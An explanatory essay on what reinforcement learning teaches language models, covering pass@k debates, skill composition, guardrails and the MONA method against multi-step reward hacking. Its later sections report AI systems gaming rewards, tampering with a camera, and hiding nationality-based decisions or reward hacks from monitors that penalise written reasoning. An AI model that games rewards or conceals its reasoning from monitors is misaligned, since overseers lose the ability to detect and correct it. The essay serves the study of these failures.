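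A base model may have several strategies for the same problem. In *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, Altabaa and Lafferty (2026) detected the strategy behind a solution from a base model's internal states, at least for simple algorithmic tasks such as sorting. They suggest that reinforcement learning could explore by deliberately switching strategies instead of sampling whatever the model tends to write, but they haven't tested this.

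### Objections to the measure

A model that gives every token some probability would solve any problem if sampled enough times, so its pass@k score depends on how many attempts, k, researchers allow. A problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts counts as within its reach at k = 1,024, although nobody could rely on the model to solve it.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, add that pass@k can miss a new skill, because the score doesn't change if a problem needs two skills and training teaches only one. They also point out that Yue and colleagues used tasks where base models already had a high pass@k, so training gave the models little incentive to learn anything new.

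*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) supports this explanation. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining hadn't covered the task heavily and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do, neither too easy nor too hard.

Another reply is that the training was too short. Mingjie Liu and colleagues made this case in 2025 with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), they argued that longer training can help a model solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. Longer training is unlikely to be enough on its own, since pass@256 in the table above was still falling after 450 steps.

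### Problems the starting model never solves

Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small model from scratch, so they knew everything it had seen. Its task was to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules. One rule might replace ae with c and another bc with a, so the model could reduce bae to bc and then to a. The pretraining data contained only single steps, such as bae to bc.

They then used GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with a reward of 1 for reaching a target letter in the right format. The reward didn't depend on whether each step followed the rules. Solutions could be at most 256 tokens long, which was too short to solve the harder problems by applying one rule at a time.

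At the two hardest of five levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to go straight from "bae" to "a" and to make unrelated replacements in the same step. These shortcuts became common only after the model had improved at single steps.

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, in which a model generates its own attempts and then learns to imitate the successful ones. Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster at first but soon levelled off. The model trained this way also tried many shortcuts, but most of them were invalid. Imitation copies any bad steps that a successful attempt contains. GRPO also lowers the probability of steps that are more common in failed attempts at the same problem, so it filtered out many of the bad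 steps.

The model still needed runs of consecutive reductions in its pretraining data to find shortcuts reliably. About the same number of reductions scattered through the data was not enough.

The result also held for Qwen3-4B, an existing language model with 4 billion parameters, on simplifying logical circuits. The researchers first taught it single steps by example. At four levels where solutions made of single steps were too long, reinforcement learning let it solve 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems within 16 attempts. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts. The trained model also learned to simplify "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" to X, which is valid because "Y exclusive-or Y" is always false. It applied this shortcut correctly in seven of nine circuits, although nobody had demonstrated it and no training problem required it.

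These shortcuts count as novel strategies under the definition used here, though modest ones. Each compresses steps the model already knew, and the length limit kept the starting model from solving the problems. The researchers had also chosen training problems that rewarded shortcuts.

### Borrowing a few decisions from the trained model

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, asked which of the changes in a trained model's behaviour account for its better scores. They took Qwen3-4B-Base and a copy that they had trained with GRPO, then altered how the base model wrote its answers to 120 AIME problems. Training had raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%. For each alteration, they calculated

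recovery = (altered base model − base model) / (trained model − base model)

using the pass@1 scores.

If training only raised the probability of responses that were already likely under the base model, sampling those responses more often might have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues tried a sampling method that strongly favours them. It helped somewhat on an easier set of problems but gave no consistent gain on the AIME.

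They then ran both models together, comparing the two models' top choices at each token. If the choices differed, they used the trained model's; otherwise, the base model continued as usual. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but pass@1 rose to 18.44%, recovering 90.5% of the gain.

| How the base model wrote its answers | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| As usual | 10.00% | 30.00% |
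| Starting with the word "Alright" | 13.23% | 35.00% |
| Starting with "Alright", then using its own top choice wherever the models disagreed | 14.74% | 36.67% |
| Using the trained model's choice wherever they disagreed | 18.44% | 43.33% |
| Writing "Wait" at points set by a fixed rule | 4.48% | 20.83% |
| Trained model, for comparison | 19.32% | 40.00% |

The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with that word recovered 35% of the gain. The trained model's later choices contributed more, adding another 5.2 percentage points. A few words could have such a large effect because the base model continued from them. With the trained model's tokens inserted, the base model's responses were almost twice as long as usual.

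The benefit came from more than telling the model to check its work. The trained model seems to have learned where a check or a different phrase would help, which a fixed rule couldn't reproduce. In one successful response, it chose "Wait" after a sum, which led to a check for double-counting. But when the researchers used fixed rules to insert "Wait", accuracy fell by more than half. In a sample of successful responses, three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.6% were openings, pauses or the prefix "Re".

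Training also made the responses less varied. Across 16 responses to a problem, the base model produced an average of 15.6 different openings, compared with 3.2 for the trained model and 9.7 for the base model with borrowed tokens.

This variety may explain the results with more attempts. In a larger run, the base and trained models had almost the same pass@256, at 61.6% and 61.4%, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. The base model with borrowed tokens reached 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model is probably real, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Randomly choosing the base or trained model for each whole response, in proportions that gave the same pass@1 as borrowing tokens, reached only 61.5%.

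The trained model's good decisions can therefore be separated, at least partly, from its loss of variety. Those decisions are more useful than its own pass@256 suggests. But Zhang and colleagues caution that the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning created ways of reasoning that the base model lacked. The combination also runs two models at every token, so each attempt takes more computation than with either model alone.

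### Learning functions separately and then combining them

Yuan and colleagues directly tested whether teaching a model the parts of a task prevents it from finding new combinations of them. They made up 25 operations on strings of letters and gave them meaningless names. For example, one removes repeated neighbouring letters and another reverses the string. Applied in that order, they turn "tiheass" into "tiheas" and then "saehit".

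An 8-billion-parameter model first learned each function separately by imitating correct solutions, then practised without seeing the definitions. The researchers tested it on combinations of functions that it hadn't used in this second stage.

| Practice after learning the functions | Two functions combined | Three functions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Single functions, outcome reward | Below 25% | Near 0% |
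| Pairs, imitating its own correct solutions | 15% | 2.6% at most |
| Pairs, outcome reward | 64% | 27% |

Only reinforcement learning on pairs taught the model to combine functions well, and the skill extended to chains longer than those it had practised. On chains of four, accuracy rose from 1% to about 15%. The other models usually ignored part of the chain or misread its order. When the model trained on pairs with an outcome reward failed, it had usually got an individual function wrong.

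The pass@k results also differed from those of Yue and colleagues. The gap between the trained and starting models shrank with more attempts on problems with one or two functions, but on chains of five functions it grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024.

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, found that teaching a model the parts of a task first could work better than teaching it the whole task. Their questions about fictional people required the model to combine a fact it had memorised with one in the text it was given. Supervised training on complete questions gave 90% accuracy on familiar kinds of question but only 18% on questions involving unfamiliar relationships, and reinforcement learning then added almost nothing. A model that had learned the two skills separately started with much lower scores on familiar questions,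 but it improved greatly with reinforcement learning on complete questions and did better on the unfamiliar ones. The model had to learn both skills beforehand for reinforcement learning to have this effect.

Other experiments show limits to this effect. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned to solve longer chains of algebra problems only if their supervised training had included some short chains. Without any, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the models could do each part. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on separate maths skills often scored above 69% on each but rarely combined them successfully. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of combined problems in training.

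Models trained on combinations of skills often learn to handle larger combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of maths problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. In four models, training on these pairs raised accuracy on chains of three by 10 to 29 percentage points compared with training on ordinary problems. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to build expressions with structures that hadn't appeared in training, although lopsided ones such as a − (b × (c + d)) remained difficult.

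Teaching a model individual skills therefore doesn't stop it from finding new ways to combine them, and can make those combinations possible. The harm comes from rewarding only the individual skills, because the reward then doesn't train the model to combine them. The robot in the two-room maze had a similar problem, since it learned to leave the first room quickly regardless of what came next.

### Training environments for particular jobs

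The same issue arises in a dispute about how AI companies train models for work. In 2025 and 2026, they invested in training environments that imitate specific office or coding tasks, such as filling in a spreadsheet or fixing a bug, and reward the model for a correct result. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in a December 2025 essay that if models were about to learn on the job as people do, nobody would need to build in these skills beforehand. One reply is that practice at one job may also help with others.

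Yuan and colleagues found some transfer of this kind. Practising combinations of string functions raised a model's accuracy on a number game from about 17% to 35%, although it had never practised the game with reinforcement learning. The model had already learned the game's basic skills, however, and a model without them failed completely. An environment might therefore teach a general ability to combine skills, but it can't replace the skills that another task requires.

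How designers divide a task also affects what models learn. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained some models to make a single change to a list or other data structure, and others to make a series of changes. Both groups received a reward only for the correct final result. Training on single changes carried over poorly to the longer tasks. Training on the longer tasks improved performance on them and largely preserved or improved performance on single changes.

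Part of the reason is that errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes ten steps in a row only about 60% of the time. Later steps also start from situations that a model rarely encounters when it practises one step at a time. In early trials, requiring models to report their intermediate results made their final answers less accurate, possibly because it restricted how they could reason.

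He and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small test of tool use, in which a model turns a user's request into calls to software functions. Models that practised requests needing one function call did poorly on requests needing several, while those that practised the longer requests did well on both. This suggests that designers should build environments around whole assignments rather than isolated commands. There is less evidence that a few environments will be enough, because the data-structure training brought only modest gains on tasks that needed skills the models hadn't practised. These were small models doing short tasks, so the results may not apply to the environments companies use for their largest models.

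### What the mathematical discoveries of 2026 can show

In 2026, AI systems solved major open problems in mathematics. A proof that nobody had found before counts as new under even the strict tests of novelty, so these systems can do more than repeat what people have written. But a proof doesn't show which part of the system made the discovery possible. The most important factor might be the mathematics in the pretraining data, reinforcement learning, a search through many attempts, or the people who chose the problem and the tools. Abdulsalam and colleagues note that when a trained model does something new, researchers usually can't tell whether the behaviour was absent from the base model, rare in it, or already present in its pretraining data.

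These explanations are harder to tell apart when a program checks the proofs, because the system can discard any number of failed attempts. If a base model would find a certain proof once in 10,000 attempts, a system that made 100,000 attempts would almost certainly find it without reinforcement learning. If the base model's chance were one in a billion, and training raised it to one in 10,000, training would have made the discovery possible in practice. In both cases, the base model could in principle have written the proof.

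To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, a developer would have to give the base model the same problem, tools and number of attempts as the trained model. The developer would also have to disclose the training, including whether it rewarded only finished proofs or also used human solutions and graded steps. Critics claim that such help makes discoveries less likely, but without this information a discovery is not evidence for or against that claim.

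## Guardrails, approval and the exploitation of flawed rewards

A guardrail is a rule, penalty or approval requirement that limits what an agent may do or what earns it reward. Designers usually add progress rewards, sub-tasks or demonstrations to help an agent succeed more often, but they add guardrails because they find some ways of succeeding unacceptable. The same limits can keep an agent away from both harmful and useful strategies that nobody foresaw, and designers who add them may be willing to lose some discoveries.

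### Four guardrails for the warehouse

Suppose the robot's first move towards the hatch takes it into a service area where people work, and the designer would prefer it to stay out. Without a guardrail, the hatch route still returns 0.656 and the door route 0.478.

The designer can forbid the action by removing that first move from the robot's choices. No policy can then use the hatch, however large the reward at the exit.

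A limit on expected cost is more flexible. Each step has a cost c as well as a reward r, and the agent looks for the policy that will

maximise E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

subject to E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …] ≤ d

where E is the average over episodes and d is the limit. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. Suppose entering the service area costs 1 and every other move costs 0. If d is 0, the robot can never use the hatch. If d is 0.1, the best policy picks the hatch at random on one trip in ten, which returns 0.1 × 0.656 + 0.9 × 0.478, or about 0.496. The limit rules out every policy that uses the hatch more often, but it applies to the average, so it doesn't prevent any particular trip.

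A penalty lowers the return of a route but does not rule it out. If the designer subtracts p from the reward when the robot enters the service area, the hatch route returns 0.656 − p and remains the best route until p exceeds about 0.178.

The designer can also have an overseer score each move by how useful it looks, and train the robot to choose the move with the highest score. An overseer who knows only about the door would give the first step towards the hatch a score of 0. An overseer with a floor plan might see that the hatch leads outside and give that step 0.656, even if nobody had ever gone that way.

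| Guardrail | Best-scoring policy | Can the robot use the hatch? |
|---|---|---|
| Service area forbidden | Door | No |
| Average cost of at most 0.1 | Hatch on one trip in ten | On up to 10% of trips |
| Penalty of 0.1 | Hatch (0.556 against 0.478) | Yes |
| Penalty of 0.2 | Door (0.478 against 0.456) | Yes |
| Approval from someone who knows only the door | Door | Yes, but its first step earns no approval |
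| Approval from someone with a floor plan | Hatch | Yes |

Guardrails also affect what the robot finds in limited training. If the designer forbids the service area, a robot that moves at random needs about 49,000 episodes on average to get out, compared with about 1,000 when both routes are open. But a rule can speed up learning if it removes only useless moves. If the designer forbade one of the moves into the shelving on every square, the robot would find the hatch once in 243 episodes instead of once in 1,024.

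The hatch route is still the best with a penalty of 0.1, but the robot incurs the penalty on its first move and receives no reward until it reaches the exit. It may therefore learn to avoid the service area before it discovers where the area leads. Approval instead gives the robot useful feedback on its first move, so it learns quickly, but it learns only what the overseer can recognise.

### Prices and prohibitions

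A penalty can stop working when the rewards change. With a penalty of 0.2, the robot uses the door. If the designer later doubles the reward at the exit, the hatch route returns 1.312 − 0.2, or about 1.11, while the door route returns 0.957, so the robot goes back to the service area. A prohibition, or a cost limit of 0, keeps the robot out whatever the reward.

No fixed penalty reliably produces a policy that uses the hatch on one trip in ten. With a penalty below 0.178, the best policy always uses the hatch, and with a penalty above 0.178, it never does. At exactly 0.178, every mixture of the two routes scores the same. Algorithms for constrained problems therefore often adjust the penalty during training, raising it while the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise.

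A penalty makes sense for harms that a large enough benefit would justify, such as wear on the robot's tyres. A prohibition is better for harms that the designer wouldn't accept however large the benefit, if the designer can list the actions that cause them. In *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent that manages a data centre's workload. Its designers could let it do anything within a safe range of settings. Designers could similarly prevent a computer-using agent from permanently deleting files. But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues warn that this works only where people know which actions are dangerous and there are few ways to bring about any given result. In most real situations there are many ways.

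They also discuss the penalty that many developers use to keep a trained policy close to its starting point, like AlphaStar's penalty for departing from human play. They point out that the distance it measures is not directly related to how dangerous, or even how surprising, an action is. It can discourage a harmless new strategy as strongly as a harmful one.

### Discoveries and exploits come from the same search

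Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely when they lead to reward. The algorithm has no other information about what the designer wants, so it can't distinguish welcome surprises from unwelcome ones.

AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol was a famous and welcome surprise. Top players at first took it for a blunder, but after the game experts understood that it was brilliant.

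In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent that made an unwelcome discovery in a boat-racing game called *CoastRunners*. They had trained it on the game's score, which rewarded hitting targets along the course, not progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept crashing and catching fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

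In both cases, nobody had specified the strategy, and training found it because it scored well. DeepMind wanted AlphaGo to win and rewarded it for winning, whereas OpenAI wanted its boat to finish the race but rewarded it for points. Farquhar and colleagues define reward hacking as getting a high reward in a way that the designer wouldn't want if they understood it. By that definition, the boat's circling would have been a discovery rather than a hack if OpenAI had wanted as many points as possible.

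Developers mostly deal with reward hacking by patching, which means noticing the bad behaviour and changing the reward. Patching prevents few discoveries because it removes only exploits somebody has already seen. Anyone watching the boat could see that something was wrong, but a strange move is harder to judge when the system is better at the task than its overseers, as the first reactions to AlphaGo's move show. Farquhar and colleagues add that patching works only if developers can fix the reward without breaking the agent, and can replace the agent before it does serious damage.

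Reward hacking still occurs in language models. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* describes a 2026 study in which Sid Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute trained four open models on programming problems, and the models consistently learned to exploit the reward. The newest commercial models may do this less often. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reported findings that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, although such findings can include only detected cheating.

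### Optimising one step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues wanted a method that would still work when the overseer can't detect the exploit. They called it MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and the rewards that follow. MONA trains the agent to choose the action a in state s that has the highest value of

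rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. The agent looks one step ahead, and the overseer's foresight replaces the rest of the planning.

MONA's formula is almost the same as that of a learner that takes one-step advice from an expert, and it has the same guarantees, but the methods have different purposes. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan shortened the horizon to speed up learning and then usually lengthened it again, while MONA keeps it short so that later rewards never reinforce earlier actions.

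Farquhar and colleagues define multi-step reward hacking as reward hacking that requires at least two steps. Suppose an agent can do something on its first step that makes the grading of its second step unreliable. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the inflated grade makes the first step more likely next time. With MONA, the first step becomes more likely only if it looked useful to the overseer when the agent took it.

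Farquhar and colleagues proved a version of this using causal diagrams. A MONA agent can gain from an action's influence on the current state and rewards, but not on later ones. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as a chatbot's flattering answer. Designers therefore have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge.

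### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In each, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

In the first environment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness, but not for thoroughness. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, so its programs passed them without solving the full problem. With MONA, it got a lower reward in training but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times. They instructed the model to program badly at the start, because it would otherwise have had little to learn.

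The second environment used invented loan applications. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. Cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time, so a model that ignored nationality couldn't get a perfect score.

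The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than should have been possible without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, which showed that its decisions still depended on nationality. The MONA model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its performance.

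The third environment, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but an agent that tampered with the camera could push in a second box for more reward. Each box earned a reward of 1, and each step carried a penalty of 0.01. Episodes were limited to 50 steps, so the penalties could total at most 0.5 and a second box always increased the total reward.

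In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) gives the rates from the original team's published data and adds a test in which a simple learned model gave the approval.

| Training method | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The 0% cheating rate for learned approval is weak evidence of safety, because Heath's agents mostly failed at the task, and an agent that can hardly push a box has little chance to cheat. He trained them for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once.

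Farquhar and colleagues calculated the exact approval from a policy that already did the task as intended, so the overseer had nothing to learn from the agent. The result shows that good foresight can replace long-term rewards, but it doesn't show whether this works for new strategies. When they added random errors to the approval, agents needed to look more than one step ahead to do the task. Even with large errors, there was a horizon at which they did it well without tampering.

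### Penalties on written reasoning

The monitor in the loan experiment penalised what the model wrote, while the final reward still depended on its decision. Google has since reported results from a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes these results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but the share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

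The model was still exploiting the reward, since signs of reward hacking in its solutions increased by 26% during training. In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacks were about as frequent at the end as at the start.

A penalty on a step may change only what the grader can see in that step, not the behaviour the designer wants to prevent. If the outcome reward still favours a shortcut, the model can get more reward by leaving the shortcut out of its written reasoning than by giving it up. The exploits are then no less frequent, and the designer has lost one way to notice them. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria.

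Their loan experiment is less clear evidence for this. In one version, they accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the results were much the same. They think the model was already inclined not to mention it. The monitor therefore may not have caused the concealment, although it clearly failed to detect the use of nationality.

### How much the overseer may learn from results

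MONA works only if approval depends on how good an action looks in advance. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues instead based approval on outcomes. They had a frozen copy of the model make a decision from each rewritten application, and used the reward for that decision as the approval. This restored the incentive that MONA was meant to remove, and nationality began to affect the decisions again, even though the model in training still looked only one step ahead.

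They describe a range of ways to produce approval, from the most restrictive to the least:

1. The overseer asks whether the action would help them finish the task themselves.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be to an agent that continues in its own way.
3. The overseer asks a better predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator and uses the result.
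5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer uses that result.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real world, which is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second option to be right often, because people can judge many plans that they couldn't have made or carried out. A MONA agent can therefore do better than its overseer and may find strategies the overseer hadn't considered. But each step has to look worthwhile to the overseer before anyone has seen its results.

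Designers can also lengthen the horizon, so that the agent counts several real rewards before the overseer's estimate takes over. This usually improves performance but leaves more room for multi-step hacks. Performance can also get worse, as in one example from the paper where an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

### The cost of approval

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA may reduce performance. An agent trained this way won't learn strategies that people can't understand, whether harmful or excellent. They write that AlphaGo's 37th move would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA, because the move's foresight surprised people.

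In the programming experiment, the MONA models tried multi-step hacking strategies during training but didn't learn them, because the later reward didn't reinforce the earlier step. A good strategy with an unpromising first step would be lost in the same way. If the warehouse overseer knew only about the door, the robot could leave through the hatch a hundred times without becoming any more likely to take the first step towards it.

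AI safety researchers disagree about whether this loss of performance is acceptable. Some see supervised and reinforcement learning as two ends of a spectrum and want many options in between, so that developers can trade some performance for safety. Developers already make a crude version of this trade when they choose supervised learning for a task that reinforcement learning would do better. Supporters also hope that systems with less freedom to plan would have less incentive to, for example, create other agents to help them. The idea began as an imprecise intuition, but MONA gives developers specific things to adjust, namely its horizon and the method of approval.

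Others reply that developers who accept such limits will lose to those who don't. If an action works reliably but it is very hard to see why, an agent that needs approval in advance may never learn to take it, while a rival trained on results can. AI assistants could help overseers understand more actions, but by the time the overseers understood this one, stronger agents might have found others that the overseers couldn't yet explain.

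Overseers could also approve an action because similar actions have worked before. People make many decisions this way, so forbidding it would have serious drawbacks. But it makes approval depend on results again. If a company judges its network security by how rarely an alarm goes off, a change that breaks the alarm looks like an improvement, and an overseer who trusts that record will approve more changes like it.

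The objection about competition is strongest when results are easy to measure accurately. In Go, a developer who used MONA would probably lose to one who trained on wins. When the measure is flawed, a higher score can be misleading. In the programming experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning earned more reward but produced worse programs, so a company using it would have seemed ahead while falling behind. Competition could still push companies towards that method if customers and managers saw the score long before they discovered the faults.

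Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they think developers can still detect and patch most reward hacking before it does catastrophic harm. They make an exception for cases where even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable and developers don't trust their monitoring to catch every one. They developed the method mainly for future systems whose strategies people can't reliably evaluate. These systems would also be the most likely to find valuable strategies that no overseer would have approved in advance, so MONA could sacrifice the most performance in the situations it was designed for.
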